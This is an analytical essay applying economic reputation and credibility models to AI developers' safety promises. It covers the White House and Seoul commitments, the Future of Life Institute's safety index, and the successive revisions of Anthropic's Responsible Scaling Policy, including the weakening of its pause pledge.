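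Much of the disagreement about a developer's record is about k, the probability that an opportunist would have acted the same way. Suppose a company delays a release by six months, and two observers each start with a probability of 0.3 that it means what it says. The first thinks an opportunist would have delayed with probability 0.2, and moves to 0.68. The second thinks the company's big customers would have insisted on the delay anyway, puts k at 0.8, and moves only to 0.35. They agree about what the company did, so to settle the matter they would have to find out how much it lost by delaying and how much it stood to lose by going ahead.

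If a committed developer never breaks a promise, observers who see one breach will assign zero probability to the developer being committed, however long its earlier record of kept promises. That probability then stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

Real observers should rarely be this strict, since even a committed developer makes mistakes. Suppose a committed developer breaks 5 per cent of its costly promises, and an opportunist still breaks 80 per cent. One breach now lowers an observer's belief that the developer is committed from 0.3 to about 0.03, and two costly promises kept afterwards raise it to 0.38. So a developer can repair a damaged reputation by keeping costly promises, which an opportunist would seldom do.

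### How long doubt can last

These examples leave open whether being trustworthy is beneficial in the long run. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that it is under certain conditions. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but see everything that happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player will always take the action it would most like to commit itself to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, then in every equilibrium it earns at least nearly as much as if it could bind itself to that action. This holds even for an opportunist, since it can always act like a player committed to that action.

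Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a firm that chooses high or low effort and customers who choose a customised or a standard product. Customers order the customised product only if they think the chance of high effort is at least a half. When they order it, the firm earns 2 per period with high effort and 3 with low effort. When they order the standard product, it earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. A patient firm could average anywhere between 1 and 2 per period without hidden types, but with them a sufficiently patient firm is sure of an average close to 2.

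The proof rests on counting surprises. Suppose the firm always works hard. Whenever a customer thinks high effort less likely than not and then sees it, Bayes' rule at least doubles her successors' belief that the firm is committed. Belief cannot rise above 1, so it can double only so many times. In general, if opponents need a confidence of h before they will trust, the number of periods in which they doubt a player who always behaves well is at most

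log p₀ / log h,

where p₀ is their initial belief in the committed type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, gives the proof in full. With h just above a half and p₀ = 0.01, there can be no more than six periods of doubt. With p₀ at one in a million, there can be no more than nineteen.

Whether six periods of doubt matter depends on how patient the firm is. If they all come at the start, a firm with q = 0.99 still averages at least 1.88, close to the 2 it could get by binding itself. A firm with q = 0.9 is guaranteed an average of only 1.06, barely more than it could earn by slacking from the first day. A developer that releases a major model once a year and might not exist in ten years is closer to the second firm. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) makes the related point that dealings that can end early may leave too few periods to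 build a reputation.

Under the theorem, good conduct eventually convinces people that the firm will work hard, but they may never become convinced that it is the committed type. The periods of doubt can also come later. Customers could trust a developer through ten easy years and doubt it in the eleventh, when a strong model is ready before its safeguards.

Several of the conditions fit AI developers poorly. Individual customers may resemble opponents who play once, but legislatures, cloud providers and rival developers do not. Wolitzky explains that the result can fail against a long-lived opponent, who may suspect that the player will behave well only until others start to trust it. Suppose a developer behaves impeccably for three years while a legislature considers a licensing bill. The legislature has learned how the developer behaves under the threat of licensing, but before dropping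 the bill it needs to know how the developer would behave without that threat.

Reputation can also fail between two long-lived players who want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game from Cripps and Thomas (1997) in which both players gain if both choose the good action and neither gains otherwise. Each player has a small chance of being committed to the good action, yet there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. Two developers could be in this position if each would gladly wait as long as the other did.

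Levine and Fudenberg also pointed out that when the two sides do not move at the same time, different strategies can look the same from outside, and the guarantee has to be weaker. Pause commitments have this problem. A developer that would pause and one that would not will behave identically until a model arrives whose safeguards are not ready, so years without a breach may give observers no evidence of which kind of developer they are watching.

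### Why reputations fade

In Levine and Fudenberg's 1989 model, everyone sees exactly what the long-lived player did. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied the case where people see only a noisy sign of it, such as whether a product worked. They proved that an opportunist cannot forever keep a reputation for being committed to behaviour it would not choose in a one-off dealing, because observers will almost certainly learn eventually that it is an opportunist.

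Suppose a developer that tests fully gets through a quarter without a serious incident 90 per cent of the time, and one that cuts corners does so 70 per cent of the time. An incident is then three times as likely under lax testing. If observers initially put the probability that the developer is committed to full testing at 0.3, one incident lowers it to 0.125. If they start at 0.99, it falls only to 0.97. A developer with an excellent reputation therefore loses very little by cutting corners once, and is tempted to do so now and then. But over many quarters the extra incidents add up, and observers learn that the developer is not committed to full testing.

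Observers cannot safely assume that the opportunist will always be careful. If they were certain that even an opportunist would test fully this quarter, they would blame any incident on bad luck. The opportunist would then have no reason to test fully.

The theorem by Cripps and colleagues does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which they extended to noisy observation in 1992. That guarantee concerns average earnings counted from the beginning. Early periods carry most of the weight in that average, so a patient player can do very well overall and still lose its reputation in the distant future. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so nobody can use it to work out whether the reputation of a company founded in 2015 or 2021 should have begun to fade. But it does count against treating a long clean record as a reason to stop checking.

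A different problem arises when observers can see only a limited stretch of recent history. In Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), as summarised by Wolitzky, trust grows gradually after each abuse and peaks once the last abuse has dropped out of view, which is when an opportunist always abuses it again. Trusting at that point is still reasonable, because a committed player's visible record would look equally clean.

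Better observation helps because a player whose every lapse is visible can keep its reputation indefinitely. Stokey discusses Atkeson and Kehoe's (2001) analysis of a central bank that can either control money growth, which tracks inflation fairly closely but cannot be observed directly by the public, or fix its exchange rate, which anyone can check. If the bank could bind itself, it would choose whichever gave steadier inflation. If it must rely on reputation, it may prefer the exchange rate even when inflation then fluctuates somewhat more, because people will not punish it by mistake. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might do better to promise something crude that outsiders can verify, such as ninety days between announcing a model and releasing it, than a thorough internal evaluation that they have to take on trust.

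### When a tough act makes the next one harder

Keeping a difficult promise can hurt credibility as well as help it, as Masson and Drazen (1994) showed in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*. They considered a government that promises to hold its currency at a fixed exchange rate but devalues if unemployment gets too high. Holding the rate during a downturn suggests that the government is tough. But if the resulting unemployment persists, the government starts the next period closer to the point where even a tough government would devalue. Lenders may then trust the government more and still think a devaluation is more likely.

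They tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates, which widens when lenders expect a devaluation of the franc. They found evidence that a tough policy could make the promise not to devalue less credible. The evidence comes from one pair of countries, and the gap can't show whether lenders expect the government to devalue from weakness or from necessity, because they would lose the same amount either way.

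In *The Credibility of the United Kingdom's Commitment to the ERM*, Masson studied Britain's membership of Europe's system of nearly fixed exchange rates from 1990 to 1992. Using the gap between British and German long-term interest rates, he tried to separate whether the government was truly committed from whether even a committed government could keep bearing the unemployment. A later article, *Gaining and Losing ERM Credibility* (1995), explains why a single indicator can mislead. High unemployment suggests that the government is tough, but it also makes a devaluation more likely whether or not the government is tough. In *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?*, Velasco and Neut make a similar distinction for public debt, between governments that choose to default and those that cannot avoid it.

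The earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Before any promise has come due, observers expect the developer to keep a costly one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. After it keeps one, the probability they assign to its being committed rises from 0.3 to 0.68. If the delay did no lasting damage, they should now expect it to keep a second costly promise with probability 0.75. But suppose the developer lost a large customer and much of its cash because of the delay, so that even a committed developer would manage a second delay only half the time, and an opportunist 5 per cent of the time. The probability of a second kept promise is then only 0.36, which is lower than the original 0.44 even though observers are more than twice as confident that the developer is committed.

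As in Masson and Drazen's model, a costly delay weakens a developer's position for its second test only if the damage lasts. A developer that loses one quarter's sales but makes them up in the next is no worse off, while one whose customers have signed three-year contracts with a rival is much worse off. To judge a costly delay, an observer therefore needs to know both how much the developer gave up and what state the delay left it in.

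### Does a company have a type?

Most of these models fix the promiser's type at the beginning. That is a strong assumption for a company, which can replace its chief executive, sell a large stake to new investors and run short of money, all within a year.

Mailath and Samuelson note that an economist can describe a committed type as an ordinary player whose payoffs make one action best whatever happens. On that reading, a company's type is what its decision-makers want, and it can change when they do. A company's finances fit better in Masson and Drazen's other category, the circumstances in which a promiser has to act. The distinction is useful because outsiders can often see a company's circumstances more easily than its motives. Falling cash reserves are a reason to expect less of a developer's promise, even if nobody doubts its leaders' motives.

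If a developer's type can change, old evidence should count for less. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that new people take control of a developer, and that the newcomers are committed with probability 0.3. If the developer keeps a costly promise today, observers' belief that it is committed rises to 0.68. With no further evidence, that belief falls to 0.61 after a year, 0.50 after three and 0.43 after five. The effect of a breach fades in the same way. If a breach reduced belief to zero, it would rise to 0.20 after five years, because by then somebody else is probably in charge. Observers who know whether control has changed can make better estimates than these averages.

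Turnover can also help sustain reputations. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to keep renewing people's doubts about a promiser's type, such as occasional changes of type. If observers can never be sure who is in charge, each new result still affects what they believe, and the promiser still has a reason to behave well. Wolitzky reports that even a small chance of change is enough to restore much of reputation's long-run value. If a board keeps its safety-minded founders in place forever, they might therefore face less pressure to prove themselves.

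Observers may care about a developer's competence as well as its motives. Wolitzky gives the example, from Pei (2020), of diners who want a restaurant whose chef is both talented and hard-working. Similarly, people who rely on a developer need it to be both able and willing to test its models well. A six-month delay could mean that its leaders are cautious or that its engineers cannot get the safeguards to work. If outsiders suspect the second, a careful developer may get less credit for waiting than the simple example implies.

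Stokey cites a model by Phelan (2001) in which a greedy but patient government can behave like a benevolent one for long stretches, so observers may not notice a change for the worse right away. She also finds that a simple rule can be better than discretion if a short-sighted government is likely enough to take power, because the rule restrains that government a good deal and a far-sighted one only slightly. A safety-minded chief executive who doubts her successor might accept such a rule for the same reason, even though she would not need it herself.

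## How well have AI developers kept their promises so far?

AI developers have mostly kept their easier promises, although several missed even a simple deadline to publish a document. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped the hardest promise, which was to pause if a model became too dangerous. Outsiders have too little information to judge whether developers have kept some other promises, such as protecting model weights from theft.

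### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. Eight companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the original text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model. A company earned the point if the researchers found evidence, in documents it had published by the end of 2024, that it had done what the text describes. They did not use leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole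 team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 52 per cent. (The body of the paper gives 53.3, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. These are largely the same gap, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, so signing early does not seem to explain much by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories'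 business practices better. If so, their high scores partly reflect what they were doing before they made the commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each. Protecting weights is one of the more important commitments, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

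### What the scores measure

The average of 17 per cent shows that the companies have published little about how they protect their model weights, not that they protect them badly. The researchers gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found none. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the sixteen companies build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

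Other points were easy to earn. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies had no models that produced either, so they had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84 per cent, which was better than the average for any other commitment. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum where companies can share information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. The researchers found only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, with agreements to share non-public information with the government. Every company also earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to do anyway to sell them.

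Some of the promises were too vague to test properly. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, and Meta earned this point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise, and they question whether such general commitments mean much. Read literally, the July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

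A high score shows that a company did many of the things on the list and told the public about them. It does not show that the promise was the reason, since nobody knows what the company would have done otherwise. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model, and an opportunist that wanted to look responsible could have earned most of the points. OpenAI's 83 per cent and Anthropic's 80 per cent are therefore weak evidence of whether either company would accept a large loss to keep its word. The low scores are a little more informative, because a company that does not keep easy promises is unlikely to keep more demanding ones.

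### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because one of them had a deadline. The sixteen original signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

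The Midas Project set a high bar, since a company could publish a framework and still fall short on some of its required contents. More companies pass if they only need to have published one. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says all eight of these companies failed to honour their commitment.

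Some of the eight were later than others, because four of the twenty companies signed after the summit. The UK government added names to the official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. But Mistral and Zhipu were among the original sixteen, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

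The Seoul deadline may still have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025. Some of them may have been preparing for new laws in Europe and the United States, so the Seoul promise was probably not the only reason.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of what the companies promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. The number of published frameworks also doesn't show whether a company would hold back a model that crossed its thresholds.

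### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much more than a single set of promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
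|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, not published |

These grades reflect more than whether companies kept their promises. The reviewers also considered military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and performance on safety tests, and the companies had made no promises about many of these matters. DeepSeek received an F but broke no Seoul commitment, because it never signed. Z.ai did better overall, even though it had failed to publish the framework it promised.

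The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes. Wang and colleagues could not have found this, because the White House commitments did not include a pause. These four companies also have the four highest overall grades, so a high grade does not reliably indicate whether a company will keep its hardest promise.

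The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Several of its reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns, and the institute describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on companies. A less worried panel might well have given better grades for "existential safety" (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), where six of the nine companies failed and none did better than a D+. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

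Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator concerns whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder when customers have the weights. But Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework, and it could do that whether or not its models are open.

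### When outsiders cannot recognise a breach

AI companies are secretive about how they protect their model weights, which makes their security hard to grade. Wang and colleagues gave silent companies a zero, which may be unfair to a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so. The Future of Life Institute did not grade companies' spending on protecting weights because they so rarely disclose it. This avoids the unfairness, but a company that guards its weights badly is not marked down for it.

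Economists call this problem imperfect monitoring. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies it in a cartel whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a fall in price could mean that a member cheated by producing more or that customers bought less. The paper shows that the firms can keep the cartel going by returning to ordinary competition for a while whenever the price drops below a certain level. If this punishment is severe enough, nobody cheats. The firms then know that any fall in price is due to weak demand, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass.

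Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, applied this reasoning to Barro and Gordon's central bank. His bank has a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold, which it needs to set policy. When inflation is high, the public cannot tell whether the bank made an honest forecasting error or deliberately created surprise inflation. Asking the bank for its forecast does not help, because a bank that wanted to cheat would misreport it. As in Barro and Gordon's noisy case, the public can keep the bank honest only by sometimes punishing it for bad luck.

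Penalties can cost a developer a lot even if it keeps its promises. Suppose the developer discussed earlier, which has a serious incident in 10 per cent of quarters if it tests fully and 30 per cent if it cuts corners, saves $10 million a quarter by cutting corners. If outsiders could see the testing, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough to deter it, and a careful developer would never pay. If they see only the incidents, cutting corners raises the chance of a penalty by 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be at least $50 million. A developer that always tests fully will still have an incident in one quarter out of ten, so it will pay an average of $5 million a quarter despite doing nothing wrong.

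Outsiders may not be able to impose a penalty that large. If they can take away at most $30 million in business, cutting corners saves the developer $10 million and costs it only an extra $6 million on average. Punishing every incident would then hurt careful developers without deterring careless ones.

Better information reduces both problems. Suppose outsiders received a quarterly inspection report that looked bad 1 per cent of the time when the developer was careful and 51 per cent of the time when it was careless. A $20 million penalty would then be enough, and a careful developer would lose an average of only $200,000 a quarter.

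### Which promises outsiders can check

An AI developer's private information includes its test results and its judgement of how dangerous a model is. If someone uses a newly released model in an attack, the developer can reply that its tests had put the risk below the threshold. Outsiders would find this hard to dispute, especially if the threshold is not a number. The developer may have made an honest mistake, or it may have interpreted a vague threshold in whatever way allowed the release.

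How much outsiders can see varies a good deal from one promise to another.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | The document and its date | Whether the company follows it |
| Report a model's abilities and limits | The report | Results that the company left out |
| Let outside experts test a model | The company's or the testers' account | How much access and freedom the testers had |
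| Share information about risks | Membership of a forum | What the members told one another |
| Protect model weights | A theft that becomes public | Security practices and undetected thefts |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | The wording of the promise and release dates | Whether a model crossed the threshold |

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member firms had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities, as they had agreed. It did not disclose which firms had shared what, so outsiders cannot tell how much each firm contributed, if anything.

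Even when outsiders have information about a promise, it often comes from the company that made the promise. For instance, the institute relied on Anthropic's own survey answer when it listed the company's framework as substantially implemented. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful.

A company also takes a risk when it reveals something unflattering. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that some testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before internal use begins. The advice is reasonable, but competitors that disclosed nothing about their timing could not receive the same criticism. Wang and colleagues avoided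 this problem by awarding points for good evidence without deducting any for bad. Their method encourages disclosure, but it can make a company with a mixed record look better than it should.

Another reason pause commitments are hard to check is that developers train models and use them internally before the public hears of them, so a company could pass the point where it had promised to stop without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders can, however, see when a company rewrites its promise, which is how the institute's reviewers knew that four developers had weakened theirs. If observers punish every visible revision but cannot see quiet breaches, a company that no longer intends to pause is better off leaving the old wording in place.

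## Is revising a commitment the same as breaking it?

Openly revising a commitment usually does less damage than secretly breaking it, because the people who relied on it learn of the change and can respond. But some of them cannot undo what they did because of the commitment, and a revision affects them much as a breach would. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented example of a revised commitment. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In 2026 it withdrew that promise for close races with a careless rival, where a pause would probably hurt it most.

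### How Anthropic's policy changed

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was an "extreme emergency" in which AI could help with the defence, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A footnote added that, to avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own models just because other companies' models posed one too.

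Version 1.0 also set out how Anthropic could change the policy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it, but the policy set no minimum notice period. The company expected most changes to be incremental.

By version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had reversed its position on competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, because versions 2.1 and 2.2 made only narrow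 changes. It loosened the promise considerably, yet the policy's changelog does not list it as a notable change in any of the three versions.

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic no longer promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It split the policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not "commit to following" alone. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, its channels for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

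The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if one capable rival is careless and close behind.

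| Version | If safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of stronger models | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
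| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors are careful | Most other situations, with a public account of the risks |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, and "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, making five in under five months, compared with four in the previous 29 months. Some of the later changes strengthened oversight and others weakened it. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Version 3.4 narrowed full access to those reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.1 added a statement that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it, which was already true and leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. In November 2026 the company did announce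 a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports.

### The case for version 3

Anthropic argued that the original plan had partly worked. Its staff had built better filters against biological and chemical misuse because they needed to comply, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

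Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time models became highly dangerous, but governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy, so it chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels.

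These points rest on the argument that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

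Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pressed for the change, gave a fuller defence in his own name. He was not at the company when it made the original commitments, but he wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 report in favour of if-then commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and maintains that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also argues that when crossing a threshold would have very damaging consequences for a company, the company is under pressure to decide that it hasn't crossed it.

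His description of the warning fits version 2.2 better than version 1.0. Version 1.0, from 2023, mentioned a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, a much narrower condition than competitors failing to make similar promises. Its footnote also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

Anthropic's reasons are therefore not equally strong. The strongest is that it learned after 2023 that thresholds were hard to measure, and adjusting a plan to new information isn't time-inconsistent. The hope that governments would act is a weaker reason, because version 1.0 did not make the pause depend on it. Competition is the weakest, because in 2023 Anthropic foresaw dangerous models from other companies and promised to hold firm. When that situation started to look likely, it no longer wanted to do what it had planned, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

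### What people had been told

The critics include Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. They mainly complain that Anthropic got the benefits of a binding promise while keeping the right to rewrite it. In a reply to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, one writer describes repeated conversations with Anthropic employees about an older dispute over whether the company had promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities. In almost all of them, the employees contrasted those vague assurances with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The writer exempts Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent.

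In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises and to what extent it benefited from people's reactions to them. In a second post, he concludes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thinks the exact wording of version 3 matters less than usual because the policy is designed to be flexible.

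No one has counted how many people took a job, made an investment or dropped an objection because of the pause promise, and recollections of private conversations are hard to check. But Anthropic's own statements support the critics on several points. Version 1.0 described its main near-term commitments as "difficult, binding constraints". Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was tying itself to the mast. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He does not single out the pause promise, but he describes recruits relying on the company's reputation for safety in the way the critics claim.

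A promise can still constrain a developer that is able to rewrite it, so the critics who deny this go a little too far. Anthropic had to get its board's approval for each change and publish it, which exposed the company to the criticism it then received. A developer that wants to avoid such criticism has some reason to leave its policy alone. But this restraint comes from reputation, and it is much weaker than people would expect from the word "binding".

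In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI take a middle position. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow, but they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own policies. These views are compatible because a revision can make one company's statements more accurate while making the industry less careful.

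### Exceptions, replacements and admissions

A developer can depart from its original commitment by using an exception it stated in advance, by replacing the rule with another, or by admitting that it would never have kept the rule. Observers should draw different conclusions from each.

Using an exception does not break a contingent rule, and if outsiders can confirm that the condition was met, they learn little about the developer from it. If they can't, even an honest developer loses credibility. Suppose observers put the probability that a developer is committed at 0.3, and a real emergency occurs in one year out of ten. A committed developer uses its escape clause only in a real emergency. An opportunist uses it then too, but also claims an emergency in half of the other years, so it uses the clause 55 per cent of the time. After a developer uses the clause, observers' belief stays at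 0.3 if they can verify the emergency. If they can't, it falls to 0.07, whether or not the developer told the truth.

The 2023 exception was fairly easy to verify because outsiders would probably notice a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic had agreed to consult governments. The exception in version 2.2 would have been harder to check because it depended on Anthropic's view of a rival's unreleased models and undisclosed safeguards. Anthropic has not announced using either exception. In February 2026, it said the race it feared had not begun, so it replaced the rule.

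What a developer gains by replacing a rule depends on how many people can still change their minds. In the earlier illustration, a developer that promised no laxity and then secretly cut corners gained b²/2a by surprising everyone. Now suppose it announces the change first. Customers and recruits who have not yet committed themselves adjust their expectations, so it gains nothing from them. But a share s of the reliance is impossible to undo, such as a licensing bill that legislators have already shelved. The developer's cost is then

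z = (a/2)x² − s·b·x,

where x is its new, openly announced laxity. The best choice is x = s·b/a, which gains it

s²·b²/2a.

If people can undo half of what they did in reliance on the promise, an announced revision gains the developer only a quarter as much as a secret breach would. If they can undo four-fifths, it gains 4 per cent as much. But if they can't undo any of it, the revision gains as much as the breach, and observers have as much reason to penalise it. The calculation assumes that the developer then keeps to the weaker commitment it announced.

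This helps explain why the two sides disagree about Anthropic. A customer who disliked version 3.0 could switch suppliers within months. A researcher who spent two years at the company because of the pause promise cannot get those years back, and her work has already helped Anthropic compete. Long notice would help people in her position, but Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

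Admitting that a promise was never enforceable affects observers differently depending on whether they believed it. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who know that the temptation to break the promise exceeds the enforcement never believed it, so they learn nothing new from the admission. They may trust the developer's policy more if the developer replaces the promise with one it has reason to keep. People who did believe the promise learn that the developer either misled them or misjudged what it would do under pressure. In Masson and Drazen's terms, an easier promise can make a policy more credible while the change itself makes the policymaker less credible.

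In Version 3, Anthropic replaced its old promise. It did not say that it would have broken that promise, but it did admit that some of the old requirements might be impossible to meet alone and that pausing alone might do harm. Observers should now expect it not to pause in a close race with a careless rival, whatever they think of its motives. They should also be cautious about its remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead, because that promise has not yet come due either and the company has shown that it may reconsider a commitment as the conditions for it approach.

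### Before or after the trigger

Revising a promise early generally damages a company's credibility less than revising it after the condition that triggers it has been met. People have time to adjust, and observers do not see the company escaping an obligation it already has. The company is also less likely to be revising the promise for an immediate gain.

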